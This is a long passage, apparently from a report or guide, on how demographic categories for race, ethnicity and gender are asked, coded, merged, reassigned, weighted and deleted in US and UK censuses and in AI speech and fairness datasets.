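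The older forms had a "Hispanic" option, but only in a separate question. The next question asked for the person's race and did not list "Hispanic", so many people who regarded it as their race had no option that fit. "Some other race" was supposed to be a small residual category, yet in the 2000 and 2010 censuses it was the third-largest race group in the country, and the overwhelming majority of the people in it were Hispanic. In 2020, 43.5% of people who identified as Hispanic or Latino, more than 23 million, either gave no race or were counted only as "some other race", according to the Office of Management and Budget (2024), the White House agency that sets federal statistical standards.

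The Census Bureau had already tested a remedy in 2010, by merging the questions on race and Hispanic origin into one that listed "Hispanic" alongside the races. As many as 7% of respondents were in "some other race" when the questions were separate, compared with under 0.5% when they were merged. In the 2015 test, about 70% of Hispanic respondents who saw a merged question ticked only "Hispanic", which suggests that they had no separate racial identity to report in the old race question.

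Merging the questions also reduced blanks. On paper in 2015, 27% of Hispanic respondents skipped the separate race question. Online, where the software asked people once more before letting them move on, only about 2% did. The reminder may not explain the whole difference, since different people answer online and on paper. It also didn't add a better option, so some people who would have left the question blank on paper may have ticked the nearest box online.

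The main objection to merging the questions was that Afro-Latinos might tick only "Hispanic", so the data would no longer show them as Black. The 2015 test found no significant difference in their numbers between the two formats. But in later interviews, about half of the Afro-Latino participants chose only "Hispanic or Latino" on the merged question, although they had chosen both categories when they were recruited. The test is better evidence about totals because the interviews involved few people. Still, a designer who merges two questions should check what happens to people who would have given a different answer to each.

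### Which groups to name

Whoever adds a category has to decide who belongs in it and which groups the form will mention. For the MENA box, the Census Bureau collected definitions of the region from 15 organisations and included every nationality that appeared in more than half of them. This produced 19 nationalities, and the Bureau added 11 ethnic and regional terms such as Kurdish and Arab. It left Armenians, Somalis, Turks and nine other groups out of this definition, but sampled extra people from them to see what they would choose.

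When the Office of Management and Budget adopted a MENA category in 2024, many people asked it to include Armenians, Somalis and Sudanese. It declined to list them because most had not selected MENA in the 2015 test. People's own answers are sensible evidence to use, but the test had shown Somali respondents their own group as an example of Black, and the share of Armenians under White fell by about 20 percentage points when the form included a MENA box. The agency says these groups need more research.

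A simpler rule is to name the largest groups. Under the 2024 standard, each broad category except American Indian or Alaska Native has tick boxes for its six largest groups in the United States. Large groups provide enough answers to publish, and their members are harder to identify from the results. But this rule can leave out groups that a more balanced list would include. An earlier draft balanced the MENA boxes between the Middle East, North Africa and non-Arab nationalities, and it included Moroccan. The final list follows population size, so Iraqi replaced Moroccan, and Moroccan Americans have to use "another group". Egyptian is now the only North African nationality with its own box.

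National population is also a poor guide to which groups to list for many AI datasets. A useful list includes the groups for which the system could plausibly work worse. A hospital building a diagnostic tool in a district with thousands of Yemeni patients should probably include Yemeni as an option, however few Yemenis live in the country as a whole. The voice company from earlier sections might do better to ask about first language and the region where a person grew up, because a speech recogniser has to work across accents.

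A longer list of options can collect family rumours along with identities that matter a great deal, and researchers can't tell them apart in the data. Willson and Dunston found that detailed options led many White respondents to tick every nationality they had heard mentioned at home, often without being sure of it. Several called themselves "mutts", and one described the boxes she had ticked as "more factual as opposed to meaningful". Other people welcomed the detail. A Kenyan woman who normally just ticked "Black or African American" realised that she could say where she was from.

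The name of a category can exclude people too. "Black or African American" joins two terms that some respondents considered different. A few Black Americans said they had no real connection to Africa, while immigrants from Somalia and Ghana said they were not African American. They could all tick the box, but some did so reluctantly. Testing a name on a few people from each group it covers would reveal this with little effort.

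### One answer or several

If a form accepts only one answer, people with two true answers have to leave one out. Many of the MENA respondents in Willson and Dunston's interviews ticked White as well, and one man with a Black mother and an Iraqi grandfather ticked Black and MENA. If a form offers "woman", "man" and "transgender" as alternatives, a trans woman also has to leave out either her gender or the fact that she is trans. She needs to be able to tick both, or to answer two separate questions.

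Single answers are easier to analyse because each person counts once and the shares add up to 100%. Multiple answers produce overlapping groups and many small combinations, so analysts are tempted to put everyone with two or more answers into one "multiracial" group. That group combines people with very little in common, as some members of the public complained to the Office of Management and Budget. A project can avoid much of this by counting people in every group they ticked and accepting that the shares will add up to more than 100%.

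People may not give several answers even when a form allows them to. One man interviewed for the health statistics study usually ticked both "White" and "Hispanic", but chose only "Hispanic" because he thought he could give only one answer. In its 2015 test, the Census Bureau added a note that respondents could report more than one group, and concluded that the new instructions worked better. Later testing found that the note considerably reduced the number of people who gave several answers, so the 2024 standard says "Select all that apply" and leaves out the note. Nobody seems to know why the note had this effect, which is a good reason to test even instructions that look harmless.

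Changes like these can make a population appear to change. Contreras (2026), in *Fight over race questions intensifies ahead of 2030 Census deadline*, reports that the number of Americans recorded with two or more races rose from 9 million in 2010 to 33.8 million in 2020. The Census Bureau attributes a substantial share of the increase to better question design and changes in how it processed the answers.

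### Leftover options, refusals and write-in lines

Even a good list will miss someone, so most forms need a residual option. It can also warn the designer of gaps in the list, but only if someone monitors how many people choose it. The growth of "some other race" showed that the Census Bureau's list no longer matched the way many people saw themselves, yet the Bureau took decades to act on it.

The word "other" can sound like a judgment of the person. The 2024 standard removed it from the category previously called "Native Hawaiian or Other Pacific Islander" and uses "another group" for people whose nationality isn't listed. But this option appears within each broad category, and there is no general residual category, so people whose nationality isn't listed must first decide whether they are, say, Asian or White. The form used in the health statistics interviews did have a general "something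 else" option, where one person wrote "Armenian" and another wrote "Jewish".

"Prefer not to say" should be a separate option because it serves a different purpose. It distinguishes people who decline to answer from those who overlooked the question or found no option that fitted. On a form that requires an answer, it also lets people decline without giving a false one. The Office of Management and Budget forbids federal agencies to offer it, to keep the data as complete and consistent as possible, though people can almost always leave the question blank. The agency's concern is reasonable, since an opt-out that takes one click may attract people who would otherwise have answered. But a blank is hard to interpret, as the survey of European pupils showed. For a company collecting voices from volunteers, knowing which answers people chose to withhold seems worth losing a few.

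A write-in line lets people name themselves, but fewer will use it than would tick a box. In both the 2010 and 2015 tests, Hispanic respondents gave less detail about their origins when they had to write it in than when they had tick boxes. The version that performed best in 2015 had boxes for the most common groups and a line for the rest. It collected at least as much detail as the separate questions for every major group except American Indian and Alaska Native respondents, who gave less on the paper form. Their boxes had broad labels such as "American Indian" and "Central or South American Indian", whereas many people would have named a tribe. Poorly chosen boxes can therefore collect less detail than an empty line.

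Write-in answers also include jokes (Bentley and Jones mention "Human" and "Martian") and have to be turned into data afterwards. If nobody has time to do that, people who write in their identity won't get the recognition they were led to expect.

For the voice company's small test set, these choices might lead to a question like this:

> Which of these describe your gender? Select all that apply.
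>
> Woman / Man / Non-binary / I use another term: ________ / Prefer not to say

This list is close to the one that Spiel, Haimson and Lottridge recommend in their guide to gender questions, which has "prefer to self-describe" in place of "other". If the company also needs to know whether its product works for trans people, it should ask about that separately. Volunteers can say that the question itself makes no sense to them only by writing it on the line.

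### Small groups and mistaken ticks

The main argument against adding an option for a very small group is that other people will tick it by mistake. Suppose a million people answer a question, and the 2,000 who belong to a group (0.2%) all tick its box. If 0.2% of the other 998,000 tick it by accident, they add 1,996 wrong answers, and about half of the people recorded in the group don't belong to it.

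The same rate of mistakes does much less damage to a larger group:

| True size of group | Real members | Mistaken ticks | Share of recorded group who are errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 2,000 | 1,996 | 50% |
| 1% | 10,000 | 1,980 | 17% |
| 5% | 50,000 | 1,900 | 4% |

An error rate of 0.2% is plausible, because people slip, misread and answer in a hurry. Some officials who worked on the 2024 standard worried that if the categories were listed alphabetically, "American Indian or Alaska Native" would come first and a hurried reader might see "American" and tick it.

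These mistakes also make unequal performance harder to see. Suppose a speech recogniser gets 30% of words wrong for members of the group and 10% for everyone else. If half of the people labelled as members were put there by mistake, the group's measured error rate will be about 20%, and the gap will appear to be about 10 percentage points instead of 20. An auditor might decide that a gap of that size is too small to worry about.

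This is a serious problem, but leaving out the option does not solve it. Without the box, the 2,000 members have to choose another option, so the dataset contains 2,000 wrong labels instead of 1,996. The recogniser's overall error rate is 10.04%, and nobody can identify the people for whom it fails. With the box, the company at least has a recorded group in which half the people belong, and it can try to remove the others. It could show everyone a summary of their answers before they submit the form. If that caught nine out of ten mistakes, errors would fall to about 9% of the recorded group. Asking only the people who ticked the rare box to confirm it would require fewer checks, but it would single them out for doubt.

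The calculation also assumes that every member of the group ticks the box. Where people are afraid to tick it, the recorded group can include many people counted by mistake and still be smaller than the actual group.

### The gender identity question in England and Wales

The 2021 census of England and Wales tested this argument by asking everyone aged 16 and over, for the first time, "Is the gender you identify with the same as your sex registered at birth?" People could answer "yes", answer "no" and write in their gender identity, or leave this voluntary question blank. About 45.4 million said yes and 262,000, or 0.5% of that age group, said no.

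Of those 262,000 people, 118,000 wrote nothing on the line. Some may have been trans people who didn't want to give details. But if one in 400 people who should have ticked "yes" ticked "no" by mistake, that alone would account for about 114,000 answers.

The highest shares of "no" answers came from Newham and Brent, two London boroughs where many residents' first language is not English, so some of these answers may have been mistakes. The Oxford sociologist Michael Biggs argued that the question had confused people who were less fluent, and the Office for National Statistics (ONS), which ran the census, later acknowledged that some respondents may not have understood it as intended. The wording requires a reader to know that gender identity and registered sex can differ, compare the two, and then realise that "yes" is the answer for most people.

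In September 2024 the Office for Statistics Regulation, the UK's statistics watchdog, confirmed that the estimates would no longer be accredited official statistics. The ONS had requested the change, and the estimates became "official statistics in development", a label for figures that users should treat with caution.

The ONS has not concluded that the total was too high. About 2.9 million people left the question blank, and if 4% of them were trans, their missing answers would roughly offset the 118,000 doubtful ones. That is a high share, but trans people who feared exposure had more reason to skip the question. Scotland's 2022 census asked more directly whether people considered themselves to be trans or had a trans history, and 0.44% of those aged 16 and over said they did. The similar rate suggests that the overall figure for England and Wales may be about right. The figures for particular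 boroughs or language groups, where the misunderstandings would be concentrated, are much less trustworthy.

The case supports the worry about mistaken ticks but does not support removing the question, since Scotland shows that plainer wording was available. The case also suggests that designers, who naturally ask members of the small group whether an option suits them, should test the form on people outside the group too. Most of the mistaken ticks will come from outsiders, including people who read the language poorly and have never thought about the subject.

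### US race categories from 1997 to 2026

The American experiments led to new rules, but the government has put off much of the change. Federal agencies have shared a list of race and ethnicity categories since 1977, originally to help enforce civil rights laws. The 1997 version classified MENA people as White and kept the Hispanic question separate. The 2024 standard, adopted under President Biden, introduced the merged question and the MENA category, and gave agencies until March 2029 to comply.

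Under President Trump, the Office of Management and Budget extended that deadline to September 2029, according to Michigan Public's *Trump officials propose sweeping changes to the census* (2026). It also twice postponed the date by which agencies must submit their plans for making the change, most recently to March 28, 2027, according to its own announcement. On May 11, 2026, the Census Bureau said that its largest survey, the American Community Survey, would use the 1997 categories in 2027. Some other agencies had already adopted the new categories.

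In Talking Points Memo's *Census Bureau Quietly Scraps Plan for Improved Data Collection* (2026), Meeta Anand of the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, an advocacy organisation, says that the reversal throws away years of research and a public consultation. Meghan Maury-Fox, who served on the committee that helped create the 2024 standard, gives food assistance as an example of the data's practical uses. Fewer Black and Latino people were claiming it than the number eligible would suggest, and more detailed categories might show whether, for instance, a language barrier was keeping a particular community away.

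Opponents object to the categories themselves. The Center for Renewing America, a think tank founded by Trump's budget director, Russell Vought, called the standard "a more elaborate apparatus for classifying citizens by race". In its view, finer categories generate more grievances and make it easier to defend racial targets and electoral districts drawn by race. No experiment on tick boxes can settle this disagreement, because it is about what governments should do with racial data. But the objection also applies to the 1997 list. If the government went back to that list, it would still be classifying people by race, with categories that its own tests found less accurate.

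A proposal published on September 10, 2026 is more consistent with that objection. It would ban questions about race, ethnicity and sexual orientation from the 2030 census, although no US census has ever asked directly about sexual orientation. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Decennial Census of the Population of Americans* (2026) argues that counting people to divide seats in Congress should be "colorblind" and free of questions about "immaterial personal characteristics, such as race". Schneider (2026) reports in *Millions wouldn't be counted and race & ethnicity data wouldn't be gathered* that the Bureau also expects the change to protect privacy and encourage more people to respond. According to Contreras, the Bureau says existing government records would reduce the need to ask some questions.

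Critics reply that the census is used for far more than dividing up seats. MALDEF (2026), a Latino civil rights organisation, told the Bureau that it relies on census data to bring and win voting rights cases. The American Community Survey would still ask about race. But Terri Ann Lowenthal, a former congressional census official, says in Axios' *Trump's census plan could reshape voting maps, eliminate race questions* (2026) that the survey's data are not detailed enough to enforce laws on housing, education and voting. Schneider also questions the privacy argument, because that summer the same administration had banned the privacy protections used for the 2020 census.

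If the government still produces racial statistics but takes them from existing records, it replaces self-reported labels with old answers and entries made by other people. Many of those records would presumably use the 1997 categories and show an Iranian American as White. Contreras notes that the Bureau already combines records in this way for some purposes, but that the proposal doesn't say whether it would do so for the 2030 count. The claim that a shorter form would raise response rates is easier to check, because a field trial could compare forms with and without the question.

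The public had until November 2 to comment and sent in nearly 150,000 responses, most of them opposed, according to The Census Project's *Mayors, Businesses, Bishops, and Six Former Census Directors* (2026). The responses are a poor measure of opinion on the race question, because the proposal also covers which immigrants to count and people who comment on a census rule are hardly typical. No final rule had appeared by early December 2026. The Bureau must send Congress the census topics by April 1, 2027 and the exact questions by April 1, 2028, according to the campaign group Hands Off Our Census (2026). A new president could still change course in early 2029.

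### How datasets inherit official categories

Few AI developers have to follow federal standards, but their datasets often use the same categories, partly because people copy existing forms. Developers also need something to compare their data with. Suppose the voice company recruits 1,000 Americans and 15 tick a MENA box. To find out whether 15 is too few, the company needs to know how many MENA people there are in the country. If its benchmark uses the 1997 categories, it can only make the comparison by adding those 15 people to the White total. The Insights Association, a trade body for market researchers, warned in September 2026 that without a universal benchmark for race and ethnicity, nobody could reliably generalise survey results to the public.

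Imputed labels inherit the categories more directly. BISG, which infers race and ethnicity from surname and address, cannot label anyone "Middle Eastern or North African" (MENA) because its categories don't include that option. Health researchers who work from federal records have trouble producing any estimates for MENA Americans for the same reason.

Private projects could copy a rule in the 2024 standard, under which agencies may collect more detailed categories as long as each one fits inside a broader category on the official list. The voice company can store "Iranian" or "Moroccan" exactly as the volunteer gave it and add a second column with the official category for comparisons. When the official list changes, the company only has to rebuild the second column.

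A dataset's documentation should record which version of the federal race and ethnicity categories it uses. Some agencies now follow the 2024 standard and others still follow the 1997 one, so "White" includes people of Middle Eastern origin in some federal datasets and excludes them in others. If a developer combines the two without checking, an Iranian American's label will depend on which agency collected the data.

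## Coding, merging and dropping answers

A form can offer many gender options and still produce a dataset with only two genders, because someone processes the answers before anyone trains a model on them. In February 2014, Facebook increased its gender options from 2 to 58. *The gender binary will not be deprogrammed* (Bivens, 2017) examines ten years of changes to the site's software. The new options altered only the user interface, according to Carleton University's *Bivens publishes article on coding gender on Facebook*. Bivens explains in The Society Pages' *Programming violence under a progressive surface* (2016) that the software misgendered users when it translated their chosen identities into stored data. Users who had picked one of the 56 new options could not have seen this from their own profiles. Bivens argues that having both systems let Facebook serve its users and its advertisers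 at once.

Most processing is less secretive. Someone codes the written answers, merges small groups, moves people who fit no listed category into a listed one, weights the results to match a population, and deletes any group that still looks too small. Each step has a respectable purpose but can remove people whom the form had recorded correctly.

### Coding written answers

Coding means assigning each written answer to a category that software can count. In 2020 the US census for the first time let people who ticked "Black" or "White" write in their origins. The Census Bureau coded the written origin separately from the ticked box and kept both results. Among New Yorkers who ticked "Black", it therefore counted someone who wrote "Trinidadian" as Black only, but someone who wrote "Guyanese" as two races, Black and "some other race", because the official definitions do not assign Guyanese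 people to any one race.

NYC Population Division's *New York City's Burgeoning Multiracial Population* (2023) estimates how the coding change affected the city's figures. Between 2010 and 2020, the number of non-Hispanic New Yorkers recorded as Black and "some other race" rose from 10,300 to 55,200. Over the same decade, the number recorded only as Black fell by 84,400, and some press reports suggested that Black residents were choosing to live elsewhere. The coding change could explain up to half of that fall. This is an upper limit because some of the people recorded in both categories surely do identify with more than one race. The number of people recorded as Black, whatever else the Bureau recorded for them, fell by only 9,300.

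Small projects face the same decisions with less guidance. *Nonrandom Missingness in Child Race and Ethnicity Records* (Krobath, Wilson and colleagues, 2025) pooled eight American child health studies in which parents had reported the race or ethnicity of 7,530 children. The parents had written in 101 different answers. The researchers coded these answers to the federal categories without seeing which boxes the parents had ticked. This moved 303 children (4%) to a different category, including 117 to "Black", often because a parent had written an answer such as "Haitian".

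Coding "Haitian" as Black recovers children whom an analyst would otherwise have lost in "other", although the coders, not the parent, decided that the child is Black. Under the same rules, coders counted "Lebanese" as White, a reassignment that a Middle Eastern or North African box is supposed to prevent. "Brazilian", "Jewish" and "Muslim" matched no federal category. Krobath and colleagues found no standard guidance on coding written answers, so two careful teams could easily put the same Brazilian child in different groups.

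### Sorting free text with language models

Two people can code 101 short answers in an afternoon, but a hundred thousand paragraphs would be too many for them. Wang, Saperstein and Pierson developed a method that uses language models for most of the coding (*In your own words*, 2026). Between September 2024 and January 2025, they recruited 1,004 English-speaking adults in the United States through Prolific, a website for finding paid research participants. They deliberately included many people from racial, gender and sexual minorities. Each participant wrote at least two or three sentences on each of three subjects, their race, gender and sexual orientation, then answered ordinary tick-box questions on the same subjects.

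Most participants thought their own words had added something important (67% for race, 61% for gender and 63% for sexual orientation). Minorities were more likely to think so, with odds 2.0 times as high for race, 5.0 times for gender and 2.6 times for sexual orientation. Five times the odds means, for example, that if 55% of one group say yes, 86% of the other do. Gender minorities also wrote 72% more about their gender than other participants did.

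The method turns these paragraphs into data in four steps:

1. An embedding model converts each answer into 3,072 numbers, such that answers with similar meanings get similar numbers. A single one of these numbers means nothing to a reader.
2. A sparse autoencoder, a kind of neural network, compresses the 3,072 numbers into 32 and sets all but the four largest to zero. It learns to do this while still being able to rebuild the original numbers as closely as possible, which pushes each of the 32 towards one recurring topic.
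3. For each of the 32, a language model compares ten answers that score highly with ten that score zero, and describes the difference in a phrase such as "mentions cultural food as important to identity". It makes three attempts, and the researchers keep the phrase that best separates high-scoring answers from the rest.
4. Another language model checks every answer against every phrase and records yes or no.

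The researchers ran this separately for race, gender and sexual orientation. They discarded themes that described an answer's style or fitted the underlying scores badly, and kept 26 for race, 27 for gender and 28 for sexual orientation. One answer can contain several themes, so nobody is confined to a single cluster.

Tick-box categories accounted for little of what people wrote. They explained 15% of the variation in who mentioned a typical race theme, 12% for a gender theme and 22% for a sexual orientation theme. A few themes closely followed a category, such as "mentions being Black or African American", at 77%. The low figures partly reflect the questions, which invited people to discuss customs, languages and life experiences that nobody expects a race box to record. Adding the themes to the categories improved predictions of health, which is better evidence that the text holds useful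 information. For race, the share of variation explained rose 1.9-fold for physical health and 1.5-fold for mental health. People who wrote about not fully belonging to their racial group tended to report worse health, though the researchers treat this pattern as exploratory.

To check the last step, the researchers compared the model with human annotators on 24 themes, using 100 answers for each. The median agreement was 0.65, where 1 is perfect. It was 0.77 for race, 0.67 for sexual orientation and 0.54 for gender. Gender was also the subject on which minorities most often said their own words mattered.

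The autoencoder has room for only 32 topics, so it favours common ones and can miss others. The researchers read 100 answers on each subject to see what it had missed. Of the race answers, 5% discussed discrimination and 5% discussed racial privilege, but neither topic had a theme. Allowing 64 topics recovered many of the missing ones but produced near-duplicates. A sample of 100 answers also reveals little about very small groups, because an identity that one person in 250 mentions has about a two-in-three chance of not appearing in it.

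A theme can also blur a distinction that matters to the participant. One participant wrote of growing up around Spanish speakers without learning the language, and received the theme "mentions speaking Spanish or Spanish as part of family or cultural identity". A linguist choosing speakers for a Spanish dataset would want to know whether the participant speaks Spanish, which this theme doesn't specify.

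Still, some older software does worse. BERTopic, a widely used tool that the researchers tested, left a substantial share of the answers out of its analysis. Wang and colleagues present their method as a complement to human reading, and suggest using it to find questions that a later survey should ask, such as whether someone is still questioning their identity. The method seems much less suitable for deciding which identities exist in a dataset. For a form with a one-line text box, where most people write a word or two, a person with a list of terms and their spelling variants will probably do better.

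### Five groups of 40

After coding, many projects apply a minimum group size. Suppose 10,000 people record their voices for a project that requires at least 50 people in each group, and the written answers include five groups of 40: Brazilian, Hmong, Iranian, Kurdish and Somali. The rule affects these 200 people, or 2% of the speakers, but doesn't specify what should happen to them.

Suppose also that the file contains 1,000 other Asian speakers, that everyone speaks the same number of words, and that a speech recogniser gets 30% of the Hmong speakers' words wrong and 10% of everyone else's.

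| Treatment | People in the file | Where the Hmong speakers are | Error rate a developer would see for them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep all groups | 10,000 | A group of 40 | 30% |
| Delete small groups | 9,800 | Nowhere | None |
| Merge into "other" | 10,000 | A group of 200 | 14% |
| Reassign to listed categories | 10,000 | 1,040 people labelled "Asian" | 10.8% |

Deletion leaves a file with an overall error rate of exactly 10%, and a later user has no reason to suspect that anyone is missing. Merging leaves 200 people marked as not fitting the list, and their 14% error rate might make somebody curious. But the merged file doesn't show that one group had terrible results and the other four had ordinary ones. Reassignment keeps every recording and looks the most complete, but it hides the problem almost as well as deletion and requires guesses. Under the older American rules, the Iranians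 and Kurds become White and the Somalis become Black, while the coder has to decide where to put the Brazilians.

The number 50 has no special statistical meaning, and a group with 49 members is hardly less informative than one with 50. If about half the members of a group have some characteristic, a sample of 40 estimates that proportion to within about 15 percentage points, and a sample of 50 to within about 14.

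A more selective merger would lose less information. The Iranian and Kurdish speakers together number 80, enough to satisfy the rule, and many of them speak related languages. That is a sensible basis for grouping people in a speech dataset, whereas "Other" groups them only by their absence from a list.

Merging groups can reverse a finding even when the merger seems natural. In *Building an Equitable Future Through Data Disaggregation* (Kauh, Minnis and colleagues, 2023), the civil rights advocate Terry Ao Minnis gives COVID-19 death rates for California in 2020. There were 84 deaths per 100,000 people statewide and 75 among Asians and Pacific Islanders combined, so the merged group appeared to be doing better than average. But the rate was 123 for Pacific Islanders alone and 182 for Samoans. The combined rate was low because Asian Americans had a lower rate and far outnumber Pacific Islanders.

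### Reassignment in US population estimates

The US government reassigns people on a far larger scale. Between censuses, the Census Bureau estimates the population by starting with the last count, adding births, subtracting deaths and allowing for migration. The census lets people choose "some other race", but birth and death records have no such category. To produce estimates for each race, the Bureau moves everyone who chose it into the official categories. It did this again for the 2020 census, using the five categories of the 1997 federal standard, and published the results in March 2025 (U.S. Census Bureau, *New Modified Age and Race Data From the 2020 Census*, 2025).

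Jensen (2025) reports in *2020 Modified Age and Race Census (MARC) File* that 27.9 million people chose only "some other race" in 2020, and that 94% of them were Hispanic. If someone also ticked a listed race, the Census Bureau keeps that race and drops "some other race". If they ticked nothing else, it copies the race of another member of the household or, failing that, of a neighbour in the same age group and Hispanic-origin group.

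In 2020 the copying produced implausible age patterns within some racial groups. For people who would have received a neighbour's race, the Bureau instead used their answers in earlier censuses and surveys, other government records and a statistical model. This fixed the age patterns, but the census still recorded these people under a race they had not given on the form.

In the 2000 census, 16.9 million Hispanic people, or 48%, described themselves as White alone, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Modified Race Data Summary File* (2002). After the reassignment, 32.5 million, or 92%, were counted as White alone. Of the 14.9 million who had chosen only "some other race", about 14.1 million were reassigned to White.

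This happened because the Bureau could copy a race only from Hispanic people who had chosen a listed one. About 93% of those who had chosen a single listed race had chosen White, so the Bureau recorded nearly all the others as White too. The procedure relies on the assumption that people who reject the listed races would, if pressed, choose among them in the same proportions as people who accept them. That is hard to believe of someone who saw a box marked "White" and didn't tick it. In the discussion led by Kauh, Rosalind Gold of the NALEO Educational Fund, a Latino organisation, says that the Bureau's method classifies most Latinos who skip the race question or choose "some other race" as White, and that many datasets therefore make the population look more White than it is.

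The practice does have benefits, such as more accurate death rates. If a death certificate lists a Latino man as White because it has no better option, he also has to be counted in the White population that statisticians divide those deaths by. Otherwise the White death rate comes out too high. Reassignment can also undo damage from an earlier step. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *Understanding the Modified Race File* explains that a person recorded as Black and "some other race" becomes Black only, so the Guyanese New Yorker is again counted only under the box they ticked. The Bureau also publishes the original census answers separately.

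The problem extends beyond the census because the modified figures are used elsewhere. According to Jensen, their uses include allocating federal funds and serving as "controls" for federal surveys, meaning the totals that survey results must match. Jensen expects far fewer people to need reassignment if the 2030 census merges its questions on race and Hispanic origin, a change that is now in doubt.

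### Weighting without a population total

Surveys rarely reach every group equally, and weighting corrects for this. Each person's answers count in proportion to

> weight = group's share of the population ÷ group's share of the sample

If women are 51% of the population but 60% of the sample, a survey weights each woman's answers by 0.51 ÷ 0.60 = 0.85. This calculation needs a population share for every group in the sample. The US census asks only whether a person's sex is male or female, so a survey with a non-binary option has no census figure to use for that group. *He, she, they* (Kennedy, Khanna and colleagues, 2020) compares the ways around this problem.

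| Workaround | What happens to non-binary respondents | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Assume a population share | They stay a separate group | The share is a guess |
| Estimate the share from another survey | They stay a separate group | It needs a survey that asked about both sex and gender |
| Estimate how each would answer the census | The analyst treats them as male or female | It puts people into categories they have rejected |
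| Count everyone who isn't a man with women | They join the women | It assumes that society treats both groups alike |
| Remove them | They disappear | Nobody can calculate a result for them |

Giving non-binary people an average weight of 1 is also a problem, because their treatment then depends on how well the survey reached men and women, which is no guide to how well it reached non-binary people.

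Kennedy and colleagues tested the options on simulated populations in which the three genders had different average outcomes. Modelling either the population's genders or the respondents' sexes from other data gave accurate averages for the whole population. The simpler method of assuming a share also worked if non-binary people were equally likely to tick "male" and "female" on the census, but was somewhat inaccurate if they favoured one answer. No method was best for every purpose. Modelling respondents' sexes, for instance, badly distorted the separate averages for men and women when the researchers used ordinary weights.

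The researchers then tried two methods on the Poverty Tracker, a survey of New Yorkers that had just added a third gender option. Seven of the 1,492 people surveyed chose it. The city's estimated poverty rate was 23.55% when the researchers assumed a population share for this group and 23.65% when they removed the seven people, a trivial difference given the standard error of 1.72 points. Because the choice barely changed the statistics, they felt free to decide on ethical grounds and kept the seven.

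The assumed population share of non-binary people was the same as their share of the sample, about 0.5%. The gender weight divides the first share by the second, so it is always 1 and cannot correct for non-binary people being harder to reach. If the true share were 1%, each of the seven non-binary respondents should count double. An analyst who doesn't know the true share can run the calculation with several plausible shares and report whether any conclusion changes.

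Better census questions would help more. Canada planned to ask about both sex at birth and gender in its 2021 census, which makes the adjustment much simpler there. England and Wales asked about gender identity in the same year, but the doubts about those answers also apply to any weights based on them.

### Deleting small groups

Weighting can make a small group count for more only if its members are still in the dataset. Meta released the Fair-Speech dataset so that developers could check speech recognisers for unequal performance. It contains about 26,500 voice commands from 593 paid speakers in the United States. Participants described their own gender, and some said they were non-binary. In *Towards measuring fairness in speech recognition*, Veliche, Huang and colleagues (2024) explain that they left these speakers out "to not show skewed results" because there were too few recordings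 from them. They don't give the number excluded. The published count of 321 women and 272 men adds up to 593, so the total doesn't include the excluded speakers either.

Having few recordings from a group is a fair reason for caution about a result. But the dataset keeps 17 Middle Eastern or North African speakers and 22 Pacific Islanders, and the researchers' own analysis shows how to handle groups this small. They calculated a range of plausible values for each comparison. The error rate for the Middle Eastern or North African speakers could have been anywhere from 20% lower to 64% higher than for White speakers, so that comparison is inconclusive. Compared with Black speakers, the range was 30% to 51% lower. Reporting these ranges lets readers see that 17 speakers were enough for the second comparison but not the first.

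Even if there were only two or three non-binary speakers, too few for a range to be useful, the researchers could have withheld the gender label and kept the recordings. Deleting these speakers removed them from every other comparison too, so a non-binary Pacific Islander would also have been missing from the Pacific Islander group of about two dozen. The researchers also deleted speakers over 65, again because there were too few of them.

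Deletion can continue from one stage of a study to the next. Mohammadi, Shahedi and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias*, studied how much the backgrounds of 725 annotators affected their judgements of whether tweets were sexist. They first merged 45 countries into five regions, which cut the number of demographic combinations from 266 to 117. They then removed every group with less than 2% of the annotators, including the three who had given their ethnicity as Middle Eastern. This removed 69 people, nearly a tenth of the annotators. Dropping most of the combinations with only one annotator left 56 combinations.

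After these removals, the researchers weighted the remaining annotators so that rare backgrounds counted for more, and found that demographic features accounted for about 8% of the variation in labels. Three people were too few to estimate a reliable "Middle Eastern" effect, so leaving it out was reasonable. But the 8% was calculated without the pool's rarest members, who may or may not have disagreed with the others more than average. The researchers also wrote personas, instructions telling a language model to judge tweets as a particular kind of person would, but based them on the 56 surviving combinations, so none was Middle Eastern.

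Fairness researchers routinely delete small groups from their data. In *Lazy Data Practices Harm Fairness Research*, Simson, Fabris and Kern (2024) looked at how papers had used COMPAS, a dataset of risk scores for criminal defendants in Florida that has six racial categories. Of the 59 papers that gave enough detail, 38 deleted some groups, 20 merged them, and one kept all six. None of the other 58 kept Asian or Native American defendants as separate groups, and 53 ended up with only two groups. The papers dated from 2021 or earlier, but a smaller check of work from 2023 found largely the same habits.

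Simson and colleagues suspect that convenience explains much of this, because many fairness methods are easier to apply and compare with two groups. Such choices can change a study's conclusions. Across nine papers, researchers had prepared another popular dataset, about a Portuguese bank's telephone marketing, in seven different ways. When Simson and colleagues ranked 13 models on each version, the rankings by predictive performance were similar, with an average correlation of 0.75, but the rankings by fairness had an average correlation of 0.04. Some disagreement is to be expected, because some versions measured fairness between age groups and others between married and unmarried customers. Readers can't tell from the dataset's name alone which kind of fairness a paper tested.

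### Keeping small groups without exposing them

Privacy is the best reason to merge or delete answers. If a public file lists an annotator's ethnicity, age group, education and country, and only three people share that ethnicity, a colleague might recognise one of them. A published average for a tiny group can also reveal a lot about its members. To avoid this, the Poverty Tracker withheld the poverty rate of its seven non-binary respondents but kept their answers. Its researchers could still use the figure internally, for instance to decide whether a future panel should recruit more non-binary people.

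A minimum group size therefore makes more sense as a rule for publishing answers than for storing them. For the 10,000 voices, the rule would stop the project from publishing a separate result for 40 Hmong speakers, but the developers would still see the 30% error rate and could fix the recogniser. Keeping the answers also lets a survey combine years, so a group with seven new respondents a year would have 35 after five years.

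Outside researchers can get access on stricter terms. *Queer inclusion in speech datasets* (Sheppard, Ovalle and colleagues, 2026) describes a collection of recordings from 14 people who identify outside the categories of man and woman. Anyone who wants to use it must first meet the lead researcher and explain their plans. This protects speakers whose voices are hard to anonymise, but it is slow and depends on one person's judgement and availability. Restricted files can also leak. If the likely intruder is a government that persecutes the group, deleting the labels may be the right choice, preferably after asking the people concerned.

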